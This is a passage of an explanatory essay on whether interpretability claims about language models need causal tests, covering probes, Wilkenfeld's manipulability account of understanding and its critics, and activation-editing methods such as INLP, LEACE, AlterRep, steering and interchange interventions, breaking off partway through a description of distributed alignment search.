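# Should Interpretability Test Whether Language Model Representations Can Be Causally Manipulated?

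## What it means to decode a representation and to intervene on it

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers who study language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, run two basic kinds of experiment. In a decoding experiment, they record the numbers inside the model while it processes a text and check whether they can recover some property of the text from those numbers, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural or whether a statement is true. In an intervention, they change the numbers partway through and see whether the output changes. The two experiments can give different results, because a model's internal state may contain information that doesn't affect its output. Researchers dispute what they can conclude from each experiment about what a model represents.

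In philosophy, Daniel Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013) ties understanding a thing to having a representation of it that one can modify and use. If something like that is right, an experiment that only reads a representation leaves an important part of understanding untested, because it doesn't check whether the representation can be modified and used.

### From text to probabilities

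A language model computes the probability of each possible next token, given the tokens so far. Tokens are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. A table learned during training then assigns each number a vector, which is a list of numbers, often thousands of them.

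Nearly all current language models are transformers, which means that the vectors pass through a stack of layers with the same design. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96. At every layer each token position has its own vector, and this vector is the activation at that layer and position. A layer does two things to it. First, attention adds information from other positions, as a weighted sum in which the more relevant tokens count for more. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, attention can bring information about "class" into the vector for "it". Then a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately and adds the result. Write $h_i^l$ for the activation at position $i$ after layer $l$. Leaving out some rescaling, and changing the symbols a little from Ferrando,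 Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a layer computes

$$m_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(h_1^{l-1}, \dots, h_i^{l-1}), \qquad h_i^l = m_i^l + \text{FFN}^l(m_i^l).$$

The plus signs mean that each layer adds to the running vector rather than replacing it, so information that enters early can stay there to the end whether or not a later layer uses it.

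After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the final position into one score $z_k$ for every token $k$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again.

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding describes the layers that produce an activation $h$ from the text as an upstream system, and the layers that produce the output from $h$ as a downstream system. Decoding gives researchers information about $h$, but no direct information about what the downstream system does with it.

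### Directions and probes

An activation $h$ with $d$ numbers is a point in $d$-dimensional space. A property lies along a direction in that space if moving the point along the direction changes the property and moving it at right angles does not. If $v$ is a vector of length one in that direction, the amount of the property in $h$ is the dot product $v \cdot h = v_1h_1 + \dots + v_dh_d$. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes the classic example from Word2Vec, an earlier system that gave each word one fixed vector. If you take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the nearest word to the result is "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" acts as a direction for gender.

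Such a direction need not line up with any single neuron (a single coordinate of the vector). Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that many interpretable features correspond to weighted combinations of neurons. The linear representation hypothesis is the more general conjecture that models encode features as directions or as flat subspaces of a few dimensions. It has not been confirmed, though many methods in this field rely on it.

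A linear probe is a way to search for a direction. Researchers collect texts for which they already know the property, run them through the model, and store the activations from one layer. They then fit a classifier of the form

$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

in which $p$ lists the probabilities of the possible labels, and $W$ and $b$ are the only numbers that training adjusts. The model's own weights stay as they were. For a property with two values this reduces to $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The points where $w \cdot h + b = 0$ form a flat boundary between the two classes, and $w$, which stands at right angles to the boundary, is the probe direction. If the probe classifies activations from new texts accurately, the property is decodable.

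A probe's high accuracy may not show that a representation encodes a property, because the probe learns from labelled examples and may memorise which words go with which labels. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes Hewitt and Liang's check for this, which gives words random labels so that a probe can succeed only by memorising. Linear probes tend to memorise less than more complicated ones, which is one reason to prefer them. Belinkov also notes that probes can recover a significant amount of information from networks with random weights, so accuracy above chance is weak evidence. Low accuracy is also weak evidence that information is absent, since a linear probe can miss information that a more flexible classifier would find.

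When the probe succeeds on new data, the activations do carry information about the property. Harding shows that a low enough prediction error guarantees a minimum amount of mutual information between the two, which means that knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the property by at least that amount.

### Interventions

An intervention replaces an activation $h$ with another vector $\tilde h$ during processing and lets the rest of the computation continue. The usual notation, borrowed from the theory of causation, is $f(x \mid do(h = \tilde h))$, which means the output of model $f$ on input $x$ when the experimenter sets $h$ to $\tilde h$.

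Ferrando and colleagues illustrate intervention with two prompts, "Paris is in" and "Rome is in". If the output of one feed-forward network in the Paris run replaces the corresponding output in the Rome run, the prediction changes from "Italy" to "France", even though the prompt is still "Rome is in". Changing the prompt would change everything downstream of the input at once, but an intervention changes one thing inside the network, so any difference in the output must come through that thing.

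To put a number on the difference, choose some measure $m$ of the output, such as the probability of a particular word. Let $z$ be the part of the activation in question, with $z_1$ its normal value and $z_2$ the value the experimenter gives it. Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect as

$$IE = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2)).$$

An effect of zero means this change made no difference to this measure on this input. The same change could still have an effect on another input or measure.

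### Three claims of increasing strength

Suppose a model must continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" or "are". The correct verb is "are" because the subject, "keys", is plural, but the nearer noun, "cabinet", is singular and could mislead the model. What might a researcher mean by saying that the model represents the subject as plural?

In the weakest sense, a model represents grammatical number if that information is decodable, meaning that a probe on the model's activations can tell plural subjects from singular ones in sentences outside the probe's training data. Belinkov's main criticism of probing is that researchers train the probe separately from the model, and the model's own task plays no further part once they have the activations. The probe's accuracy then measures a correlation between activations and labels. Millière and Buckner call information "epiphenomenal" if it is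 present in a model but plays no role in generating its outputs.

A stronger claim is that the model causally uses the information. If so, removing or flipping the number information while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged should disrupt the model's choice of verb. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment by Lasri and colleagues, who erased number information from a model's activations and found that its subject–verb agreement got worse.

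A still stronger claim is that the information forms manipulable structure. This requires that editing the information change the model's outputs as the new content implies, across the tasks that use it. Damaging performance isn't enough. If an experimenter changes the subject's encoded number from plural to singular, the verb should change from "are" to "is", a later pronoun should change from "them" to "it", and the model should answer "no" when asked whether there is more than one key.

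The ranking orders the claims by how much each asserts, and the other claims don't require a successful linear probe. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects. In the middle layers, activations at the objects' positions influenced the predicted count even though linear probes could only weakly decode the count from them. In the final layers, probes accurately decoded the count from activations that had no causal influence on the prediction.

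### Colour and number in two coordinates

A model small enough to work through by hand makes the gap plain. Let its activation consist of two numbers, $(x_1, x_2)$. The first holds colour, $+1$ for red and $-1$ for blue. The second holds grammatical number, $+1$ for plural and $-1$ for singular. The model chooses between "are" and "is", and its output depends only on $x_2$:

$$P(\text{are}) = \sigma(4x_2).$$

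A researcher trains a colour probe on singular and plural phrases for red and blue things and gets $P(\text{red}) = \sigma(4x_1)$, which classifies every case correctly. The researcher then takes the activation for "the red keys", $(+1, +1)$, and edits one coordinate at a time.

| Activation | Edit | Probe: P(red) | Model: P(are) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(+1, +1)$ | none | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| $(-1, +1)$ | flip colour | 0.02 | 0.98 |
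| $(+1, -1)$ | flip number | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Colour can be decoded perfectly from this activation, but the model does not use it. Flipping $x_1$ reverses the probe's prediction without changing the model's output, so the indirect effect of colour on the probability of "are" is zero. The indirect effect of number is about 0.96.

The model does not use $x_1$ to choose the verb, but if we add a second output that answers "What colour are they?" from $x_1$, the same coordinate becomes causally important without any change in the activation. Harding therefore defines use relative to a task, and a finding that a model does not use some information covers only the tasks that have been tested.

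Suppose that in the probe's training data every red thing happens to be plural and every blue thing singular. A probe that weighs both coordinates equally, $P(\text{red}) = \sigma(2x_1 + 2x_2)$, now scores just as well as one that uses only the colour coordinate. To flip the probe's prediction on $(+1, +1)$, the researcher might reflect the activation across the probe's boundary, to $(-1, -1)$. The model switches from "are" to "is", and the researcher wrongly concludes that colour determines the verb. But the edit changed number as well as colour. This is why Harding requires that an intervention leave the activation "otherwise unchanged", a condition that is easy to check with two labelled coordinates and much harder with thousands of unlabelled ones.

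The other change adds a third coordinate $x_3$, which holds a second copy of grammatical number that the model uses to choose between "it" and "them". Flipping $x_2$ alone now changes the verb but leaves the pronoun plural. The model causally uses $x_2$, but $x_2$ by itself is not manipulable structure, because editing it changes only some of what depends on the number of keys. Editing both copies together might well qualify. Something similar seems to happen in real models. Millière reports that Lasri and colleagues found separate subspaces for the number of nouns and the number of verbs in BERT, an early transformer from Google.

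### The question and the main answers to it

The question is what evidence researchers should need before they say that a language model represents something, and whether they should have to show that manipulating the representation has the right consequences.

One answer is that any claim about how a model works needs a causal test, and that a probe result is only a hypothesis until it passes one. The colour probe, for example, is perfectly accurate, but it would be wrong to explain the model's verbs by its encoding of colour.

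On a more permissive view, decoding is enough for some purposes. For example, an alarm that detects false statements from a model's activations needs to be accurate on new inputs. Whether the model's own answer depends on the direction the alarm uses may not matter much to the alarm's user, at least as long as that direction stays correlated with false statements.

Millière and Buckner argue that the usual causal tests are too weak, because an activation can carry decodable information and affect behaviour while still being a mere link in a causal chain. On the theories they survey, a representation must also be capable of being wrong. Saying when it is wrong requires an account of what the activation is supposed to track, which usually appeals to the training that selected it for that role. Given such an account, they describe a further test. Researchers find a sentence with a singular subject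 for which the model wrongly produces a plural verb, and check whether a probe decodes "plural" from the activation. They then shift the activation towards "singular" and see whether the model produces a singular verb. If both happen, that is evidence, though not proof, that the model made its mistake because its internal state had the number wrong. A different worry starts from Wilkenfeld's idea that understanding depends on the ability to modify a representation. In the experiments described here, the researcher modifies the representation, so a philosopher who accepts this idea may want to know whether the model can do it too.

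## Understanding as the ability to modify and use a representation

In *Understanding as representation manipulability*, Wilkenfeld observes that people who understand a thing can usually do more with it than people who don't, so understanding seems connected to manipulation. But he also observes that understanding is a mental state, and an astronomer can understand a star she cannot move. He therefore requires only that a person be able to manipulate her representation of the thing. He means this to hold for events, people and works of art as well as for the subjects of science.

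### The definition

Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, reproduces the full definition of URM, as Wilkenfeld abbreviates his account, before criticising it. Slightly reworded, it runs:

> In a context C, it is true to say that a thinker T understands an object o if and only if T has a mental representation R of o, T could make small modifications to R to produce another representation of o, R′, and having R′ would let T make effective inferences about o or manipulate o effectively. The context determines which hypothetical situations are relevant to what T "could" do, and how good an inference must be to count as effective.

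Wilkenfeld describes mental representations broadly, as "computational structures with content that are susceptible to mental transformations," and does not specify their form. A theory, a picture or a map in the head would all qualify.

Kelp infers from the cases to which Wilkenfeld applies the definition that the thinker must at least be able to correct small errors in the representation or use it in new cases. For example, someone may know a city well but think that a certain bridge is one street further north than it is. After one wrong turn, she can correct the bridge's position on her mental map without redoing the rest, and she can then plan a route she has never walked. A visitor who has memorised a list of turns can do neither, even if he always reaches the station on time. Because the definition uses the word "could", someone who never has occasion to revise her representation of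 a thing may still understand it, as long as she could revise it if she needed to.

Wilkenfeld's later paper, *Understanding as Compression*, gives a real example of the memoriser's problem. A fellow graduate student memorised an entire logical proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step in the middle. An experienced logician remembers a few rules and the general strategy and can rebuild the rest. Wilkenfeld uses this contrast to develop a new account, in which one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate representation.

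The last part of the definition connects the mental changes with the world. Søndergaard (2023), in *Understanding as Usability and Context‑Sensitivity to Interests*, illustrates it with a husband who reorganises the kitchen, expects his wife to be happy and finds her angry. He may be able to imagine her reactions in many situations, but if he imagines the wrong reactions, he hasn't understood her.

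Whether a person counts as understanding a subject can depend on the purpose for which we ask. Wilkenfeld's example is someone who scored 4 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement calculus exam in high school. An employer looking for a summer intern may correctly say that this person understands calculus, while a mathematics department hiring a professor may correctly deny it. Wilkenfeld suggests that the speaker's context sets the standard. Søndergaard prefers the context of whoever is assessing the claim, because people retract such claims. A child who knows that coffee comes out of a machine and that his parents are cranky without it might say that he understands coffee. Fifteen years later, having learned to care how it tastes, he says that he didn't understand it at all. If the child's own standards applied, his first claim would have been true and he would have nothing to retract.

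### Explanations, theories and Galileo's falling masses

The older view is that to understand something is to know a correct explanation of it. Kelp calls this view explanationism and traces it to Carl Hempel and Wesley Salmon, among others. An explanationist would say that a person understands why planes fly if she knows the explanation, perhaps in terms of Bernoulli's principle. Kelp calls the view's opponents manipulationists, because they hold that understanding requires being able to do certain things with a representation.

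The best-known manipulationist account before Wilkenfeld's is de Regt and Dieks's (2003). *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to scientists who can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. For example, someone who pictures a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can see that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure, before working out by how much. Which theories are intelligible depends on the scientists and the period. De Regt's later, stricter criterion, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, requires an explanation based on an intelligible theory, together with empirical adequacy and internal consistency.

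Both views have trouble with a case that Kelp takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who took it from Galileo. Suppose that heavier things fall faster. Tie a light mass $m$ to a heavy mass $M$ and drop them, and write $a(\cdot)$ for the acceleration of a thing with a given mass. If you think of the pair as two things, the light one should hold the heavy one back and the heavy one should pull the light one along, so that

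$$a(m) < a_{\text{pair}} < a(M).$$

If you think of the pair as one thing with mass $M + m$, it is heavier than either part, so that

$$a_{\text{pair}} = a(M + m) > a(M).$$

The pair can't fall both slower and faster than $M$ alone. The same reasoning works, with the signs reversed, if lighter things fall faster.

Someone who follows this argument seems to understand that acceleration in free fall doesn't depend on mass, and to see why it couldn't. But on Lipton's view she has no explanation, because an explanation would have to answer the question directly, and a proof by contradiction only rules out the alternative. She doesn't have a theory of gravity either. Kelp argues that she has at most a constraint that any such theory must meet. So both explanationism and de Regt and Dieks's account set the standard too high.

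URM fits the case much better. The person has a mental representation of two connected masses falling. She can modify it slightly, by regarding the masses first as two things and then as one, and so infer the contradiction. This illustrates Wilkenfeld's idea very clearly, since the whole argument consists of that one small change.

Explanationists can weaken their claim slightly. Kareem Khalifa proposes that explanations set the ideal, and that people who lack one understand a thing to the extent that they come close to the benefits of having it. Kelp replies with the example of a student who hears the correct explanation of falling bodies from a teacher and then Aristotle's from somebody else. She can't tell which to accept until she learns Galileo's argument. Kelp says that her understanding has then improved, though she knows the same explanation as before. Khalifa holds that knowing an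 explanation requires being able to rule out its rivals, which would mean that she didn't know it at first. As Kelp points out, that seems too strict for knowledge that people get from being told things.

### The invented elephant

Kelp thinks that Wilkenfeld's account, which no longer requires a theory, counts too many cases as understanding. He imagines a thinker who invents a very detailed story in which the Indian elephant descends from pygmy elephants that lived at the bottom of the Indian Ocean. She can vary the story, draw conclusions from it and correct small errors in it. She has a representation of the elephant's evolution that she can manipulate, but inventing the story has not improved her understanding of how elephants evolved.

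As long as the story is false, a defender of URM has a decent answer. The definition requires effective inferences about the object, but the inventor's story helps her draw conclusions only about imaginary elephants. Her inferences about real ones will mostly be wrong. For instance, she'll expect to find fossils on the seabed.

But Kelp adds that the story might, by an incredible coincidence, be entirely true. Her conclusions about real elephants would then be right and she would satisfy every part of the definition, yet she still seems not to understand, because she made the story up. Kelp also argues that if she were a biology professor, we would find it unacceptable for her to teach the story in a lecture, even as an alternative to the standard theory. He thinks the best explanation is that teaching it wouldn't advance anyone's understanding. This argument is weaker than the case itself,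 because teaching an unsupported guess as a theory misleads students about the evidence for it, and that would be objectionable whatever it did for their understanding.

Philosophers disagree about how much luck understanding allows, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021). Jonathan Kvanvig, among the most permissive, thinks a reader could come to understand Comanche history from a book full of errors if her dyslexia happened to turn every error into a truth. Duncan Pritchard and others reject this and hold that a person must get her grasp of a subject from a reliable source or method. But even Kvanvig requires that the person's view fit her evidence, and the elephant's inventor has none, so her case counts against URM on both views. URM places no condition on how the thinker came by the representation, and it seems to need one.

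### Does accuracy matter apart from usefulness?

In *MUDdy understanding* (2015), Wilkenfeld argues that he failed to appreciate the importance of accuracy in his earlier paper. He proposes that we judge understanding along at least two separate dimensions. One is how accurately a person represents the world. The other, which he calls intelligibility, is what she can do or infer as a result. How much each counts depends on the context. Accuracy matters more for writing a textbook of theoretical physics. Intelligibility matters most for building a bridge, though a builder with a more accurate grasp of the physics would understand better, other things being equal.

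His main opponent is de Regt, who had moved towards a view based on usefulness alone. De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, argues that understanding requires a theory to be intelligible but not necessarily true, and much of scientific practice supports him. For example, economists falsely assume that people are perfectly rational, but it would be odd to say that their models give no understanding of markets.

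Wilkenfeld doubts that understanding depends only on how useful a theory is. When Copernicus first put the sun at the centre, his predictions were less accurate than those of astronomers who followed Ptolemy and put the earth there, and nobody in the sixteenth century could do much else with either theory. Judged by usefulness alone, the followers of Ptolemy understood the motion of the planets better than Copernicus did, which Wilkenfeld finds hard to accept. He also imagines a world in which people predict the future from animals' livers, using a detailed theory with laws and professional standards, and are always right by pure chance. They can do a great deal with their theory, but it seems a poor basis for understanding anything.

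Søndergaard defends usefulness as the only standard. He divides it into manageability (how easily a person can work with the representation), reliability (how likely she is to succeed at a given kind of task) and scope (how many kinds of task she can do). On his view, accuracy matters because it usually makes people more reliable over a wider scope. For example, a driver who thinks her car has run out of fuel when the battery is flat will fill the tank, and the car still won't start. But some truths don't help. A father who works out that his four-year-old daughter's age to the seventh power is 16,384 has a more accurate picture of her but understands her no better. Søndergaard argues that if usefulness can account for both cases, a theory that doesn't count accuracy separately is simpler.

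His reliability condition also addresses predictions that come true by luck. It requires success across a range of situations, including hypothetical ones, and the liver-readers would fail in most of those.

Søndergaard is less convincing on Copernicus. He is willing to call the new theory a temporary setback in understanding, which is at least consistent. For readers who disagree, he suggests counting the theory's later usefulness, or judging accuracy by whether it is useful in general. Both suggestions make his view hard to test. If later usefulness counts, how well Copernicus understood the planets depends partly on what other people did after his death. And to deal with useless truths, Søndergaard restricts his principle to gains in accuracy that improve understanding, so no one can use it to predict which gains those will be.

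Neither proposal deals with the elephant story that happens to be true. The problem with that story is that its inventor has no grounds for it. Adding a dimension for accuracy doesn't help, because the story is accurate. Søndergaard's reliability condition doesn't help either, because a true account of how elephants evolved would keep leading to right answers across many situations.

### A being that knows everything and does nothing

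Kelp's other objection is that understanding may not require the ability to manipulate representations. He imagines a being that knows everything there is to know but can't draw inferences or make predictions. It wouldn't gain anything by doing so, since it already knows every result. Kelp finds it plausible that such a being understands everything. If so, a thinker can understand without being able to modify her representations.

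Kelp replaces manipulation with connected knowledge. Suppose someone knows that a drop of liquid turned litmus paper red, that acids and only acids do this, that the liquid was an acid, and that this is why the paper changed colour. If she learned each fact from a different person in a different language and hasn't yet put them together, she understands very little. Kelp holds that someone understands a phenomenon maximally when she knows everything about it and her beliefs rest on one another in the way that the facts support and explain one another. The closer she comes to that, the better she understands. Inventing a story gives her no knowledge, so it brings her no closer, whether or not the story is true.

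Kelp keeps a role for ability in his account of outright understanding. He holds that a person understands a phenomenon if she knows enough about it that she would succeed at the tasks the context sets if she also had any other skills they require. The passive being can therefore understand a phenomenon, since it has the knowledge and lacks only the skills. The account also allows that a dyslexic student, an example from Wilkenfeld, may understand a subject without being able to do any of the things that usually demonstrate it.

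Philosophers disagree about whether the skill of working with a representation is part of understanding or something extra that a person needs in order to show it. Those on Kelp's side can point out that ordinary knowledge already involves some abilities. Emily Sullivan, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that to know a traffic light is red, a person must be able to get the colour right if it had been different. Stephen Grimm argues on the other side that to understand how a thing works, a person must not only accept that its parts depend on one another but also be able to anticipate how changing one part would change the rest, as a mechanic can with an engine he hasn't seen before.

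Søndergaard doubts that we can learn much about thinkers like us from the passive being. Even if ideal understanding needs no manipulation, a thinker with limited memory can't store the answer to every question and must work most of them out. He compares this to the saying about teaching a man to fish. A man given a fish every day might never need to learn, but people don't have such a supply. This seems right, and it limits Kelp's objection. The passive being may show that manipulation isn't necessary for understanding as such, but people and computers have finite storage, so they are never in its position.

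Another difficulty with the example is that Kelp assumes without argument that the being's beliefs are based on one another, as his account requires. It isn't obvious how one belief could come to be based on another in a mind that has never been able to draw an inference. Kelp could reply that this requires only the right standing relation between the beliefs, not an act of inferring.

### What URM would require of a system

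In general terms, a system that understands something must have a representation of it, be able to change that representation, and be better able to draw conclusions or act as a result. A system can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Søndergaard mentions a student who copies all her neighbour's answers. She gets everything right, but she has no representation of the subject behind her answers and would fail if she sat somewhere else. An encyclopedia contains a lot of information about elephants but can't revise its entries. The inventor of the false elephant story can revise it, but doing so doesn't make the inventor any better at finding fossils.

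URM does not depend on what a system is made of, so *Does GPT Really Get It?* (2024) can apply it to language models. But Wilkenfeld wrote about mental representations, and in his paper on compression he treats understanding as a cognitive state of persons. Applying URM to language models therefore extends it beyond the cases he built it for.

The extension needs some care because the edits that interpretability researchers make often differ from the modifications URM describes. URM requires the modified representation to be useful for drawing conclusions about the actual object. If an experimenter flips the encoded number in "The keys to the cabinet" and the verb changes to "is", the edit has a systematic effect but not a useful one, because the model is now wrong about the keys. Millière and Buckner propose a test in which the edit corrects a number the model had encoded wrongly, which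 is closer to the correction of small errors that Wilkenfeld had in mind. Flipping a correct encoding could also be useful if the task were hypothetical, such as saying how the sentence would go on if there were only one key.

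## How intervention-based probing works

An experimenter can edit a model's encoding of grammatical number in "The keys to the cabinet" by deleting it, reversing it, shifting it by a fixed amount, or replacing it with the value from another sentence. The formulas for these edits look very similar, but the edits support different conclusions.

Two dimensions are enough to show the differences. Suppose a probe for the subject's number has the direction $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length one, and a boundary through the origin, with plural subjects on the positive side. The activation for "The keys to the cabinet" is $h = (2, 1)$, so its component along $w$ is

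$$w \cdot h = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.$$

The rest of the activation, $(0.8, -0.6)$, is perpendicular to $w$. Suppose it encodes the grammatical number of the nearer noun, "cabinet", and that the model's choice of verb follows $P(\text{are}) = \sigma(2\,w \cdot h)$, which gives 0.98 here. A real experimenter doesn't know this formula, so she edits $h$ to test whether something like it holds.

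### Erasure

The simplest edit subtracts the component along $w$:

$$h - (w \cdot h)\,w = (2, 1) - 2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6).$$

The new point lies on the probe's boundary, and $P(\text{are})$ falls to 0.5. If the model uses this direction, it should make more agreement errors. But we can't predict from erasure which verb the model will produce for a particular sentence.

In a real model, one subtraction usually leaves some of the information behind. As Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Null It Out*, several directions can each partly separate the classes, so a new probe can often still beat chance on the edited activations. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats the step. The researcher trains a linear probe, removes its direction from every activation, trains a new probe on what is left, and stops when no probe does better than guessing the commonest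 label. For a property with two values, the whole procedure amounts to multiplying each activation by one matrix,

$$P = P_m \cdots P_1 P_0, \qquad P_i = I - w_i w_i^\top,$$

where $w_i$ is the unit direction of the $i$-th probe.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test whether BERT uses a linguistic property, such as part of speech, to predict words. They erased the property from BERT's activations, passed the results to its word-prediction layer, and measured how much worse its predictions became. The drop in performance did not correlate with how well a probe had decoded the property.

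To erase twelve broad parts of speech, INLP removed 264 directions from a model's 768-dimensional activations. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) showed that linear erasure needs much less. It proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean activation. Equal means are sufficient because, for the usual (convex) measures of error, a linear classifier's average error on a class is at least its error at the class's mean. If all the means coincide, the classifier can do no better than if every activation were the same point, and then it can only make a constant guess.

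It is therefore enough to make the means equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, does so while moving the activations as little as possible on average:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} Q\, W (x - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean activation. The matrix $W$ rescales activations so that they vary equally in all directions, $Q$ keeps only the part that correlates with the property, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For a property with two values, if the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations is invertible, this simplifies to

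$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the two class means. Every activation moves along the line that joins the means, so the method removes at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also notes. An earlier paper, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), had found something similar by experiment. A single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it disturbed the rest of the space less.

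*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that the subtraction in the worked example is the same as LEACE when the activations have mean zero and vary equally and independently in all directions.

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. The layers after the erasure are not linear, so they might use number information that no linear probe can find. They might also copy the information back from another position, such as the word "keys". Belrose and colleagues therefore also applied LEACE at every layer in turn, a method they call concept scrubbing. If erasing a property at one layer doesn't change the model's behavior, the model may still use that property.

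### Moving an activation across the boundary

Subtracting the component twice reflects the activation to the other side of the probe's boundary:

$$h - 2(w \cdot h)\,w = (2, 1) - 4\,(0.6, 0.8) = (-0.4, -2.2).$$

Now $P(\text{are})$ is 0.02, and the model should choose "is". This prediction is more specific than the one from erasure, because many kinds of damage could make a model worse at agreement, but few would make it switch reliably to the verb for the opposite number.

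AlterRep, a method that Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) introduce in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, extends the reflection to all the directions that INLP finds. Let $h^N$ be the part of the activation at right angles to all of them. In a slightly simpler notation than theirs, the two edited versions are

$$h^{\pm} = h^N \pm \alpha \sum_i |w_i \cdot h|\; w_i.$$

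Because of the absolute values, every original probe classifies $h^+$ as having the property and $h^-$ as lacking it, whatever the activation encoded before. The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the edit. With one direction and $\alpha = 1$, $h^-$ is the reflection above. With $\alpha = 4$, the value they used, $h^-$ would be $(-4, -7)$, a much larger change.

They tested AlterRep on sentences like "The skater the officers love (is/are) happy", in which BERT had to fill in the verb. The verb should agree with "skater", because "the officers love" is a relative clause and the verb is outside it. They edited the information about whether the verb is inside the clause, rather than information about number. If BERT uses clause boundaries as English grammar requires, editing an activation to represent the verb as inside the clause should make BERT choose a verb that agrees with "officers". They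 learned eight directions from past-tense sentences to keep agreement information out of the edit.

In BERT's middle layers, edits that placed the verb inside the clause raised the probability of the wrong form by up to 14 percentage points. Edits that placed it outside lowered that probability by at most 2 points overall, because BERT was usually right already, but by up to 16 points on sentences it had originally got wrong. The edits had no significant effect on sentences in which both nouns had the same number, where the clause boundary could make no difference to the verb. This considerably strengthens the case, because an edit that simply disrupted the model would probably have affected those sentences too.

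Some probes are small neural networks, and their boundaries are curved, so there is no single direction to reflect along. The experimenter can instead change the activation in small steps until the probe $g$ gives the answer she wants, $z'$:

$$h \leftarrow h - \eta\, \nabla_h L(g(h), z').$$

The loss $L$ measures how far the probe's output is from $z'$, the gradient $\nabla_h L$ points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and $\eta$ is the step size. In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) made edits of this kind with probes for syntactic structure. They moved a language model's activations towards one reading of a sentence or another and looked at how the model filled in a missing word. With a three-layer probe for the distance between words in the syntax tree, editing towards a reading that called for a plural word made plural words more likely. Edits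 with a probe for the depth of words in the tree had no consistent effect. The result therefore depends on the probe as well as the model.

### Steering

Steering adds the same vector to every activation. The usual choice is the difference between the average activations of two groups of texts, for instance those with plural and those with singular subjects:

$$v = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{plural}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{singular}], \qquad \tilde h = h + \alpha v.$$

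If $v$ is a unit vector along $w$, steering with strength $\alpha = -3$ moves $(2, 1)$ to $(0.2, -1.4)$. The component along $w$ is now $-1$, and $P(\text{are})$ is 0.12. Because steering shifts the component by a fixed amount rather than setting it to a chosen value, an activation whose component was 5 would end up at 2 and still encode a plural.

This is often what engineers want, since they may only need a chatbot to be less toxic overall. It also shows that later layers respond to the direction. It is weaker evidence that the model relies on the direction in ordinary use, because a large $\alpha$ can push an activation further than any real sentence would.

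Gaintseva and colleagues treat erasure and reflection as steering with a strength that depends on the activation, $-(w \cdot h)$ for erasure and $-2(w \cdot h)$ for reflection. They also derive a version of reflection that accounts for the spread of the activations, as LEACE does for erasure. This version subtracts twice as much as LEACE does, which reverses the sign of the covariance between the activations and the property instead of making it zero.

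### Interchange interventions

With an interchange intervention, the experimenter doesn't have to calculate a new value, because she takes one from the model's activation on another sentence. Geiger, Wu and colleagues call the sentence that receives the value the base and the one that supplies it the source. Let the source be "The key to the cabinets", with activation $s = (-1, -0.5)$. Its component along $w$ is $-1$, so it encodes a singular subject. The swap is

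$$h + (w \cdot s - w \cdot h)\,w = (2, 1) + (-1 - 2)(0.6, 0.8) = (0.2, -1.4).$$

The result matches the steered activation only because the steering strength happened to be $-3$. Another source sentence would give a different value.

The formula copies the subject's number and leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged, including the information that "cabinet" is singular. Replacing all of $h$ with $s$ would also have made the nearer noun plural.

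*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) combines this swap with erasure to study how models encode the direction of cause and effect. In each pair of prompts, one is a question about whether one thing causes another, and the other is the same question with cause and effect reversed. The researchers either remove the component that encodes this direction or exchange it between the two prompts.

### Learning which subspace to swap

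All these formulas need a direction. A probe supplies one that separates the labels well, but later layers may not use that direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduce in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, chooses directions by what happens when the experimenter swaps along them. It works as follows:

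1. The researcher writes down a simple causal model of the task. For agreement, it could have one intermediate variable, the subject's number, which determines the verb.
2. She picks a base and a source sentence and works out which verb the causal model would give for the base if the number came from the source.
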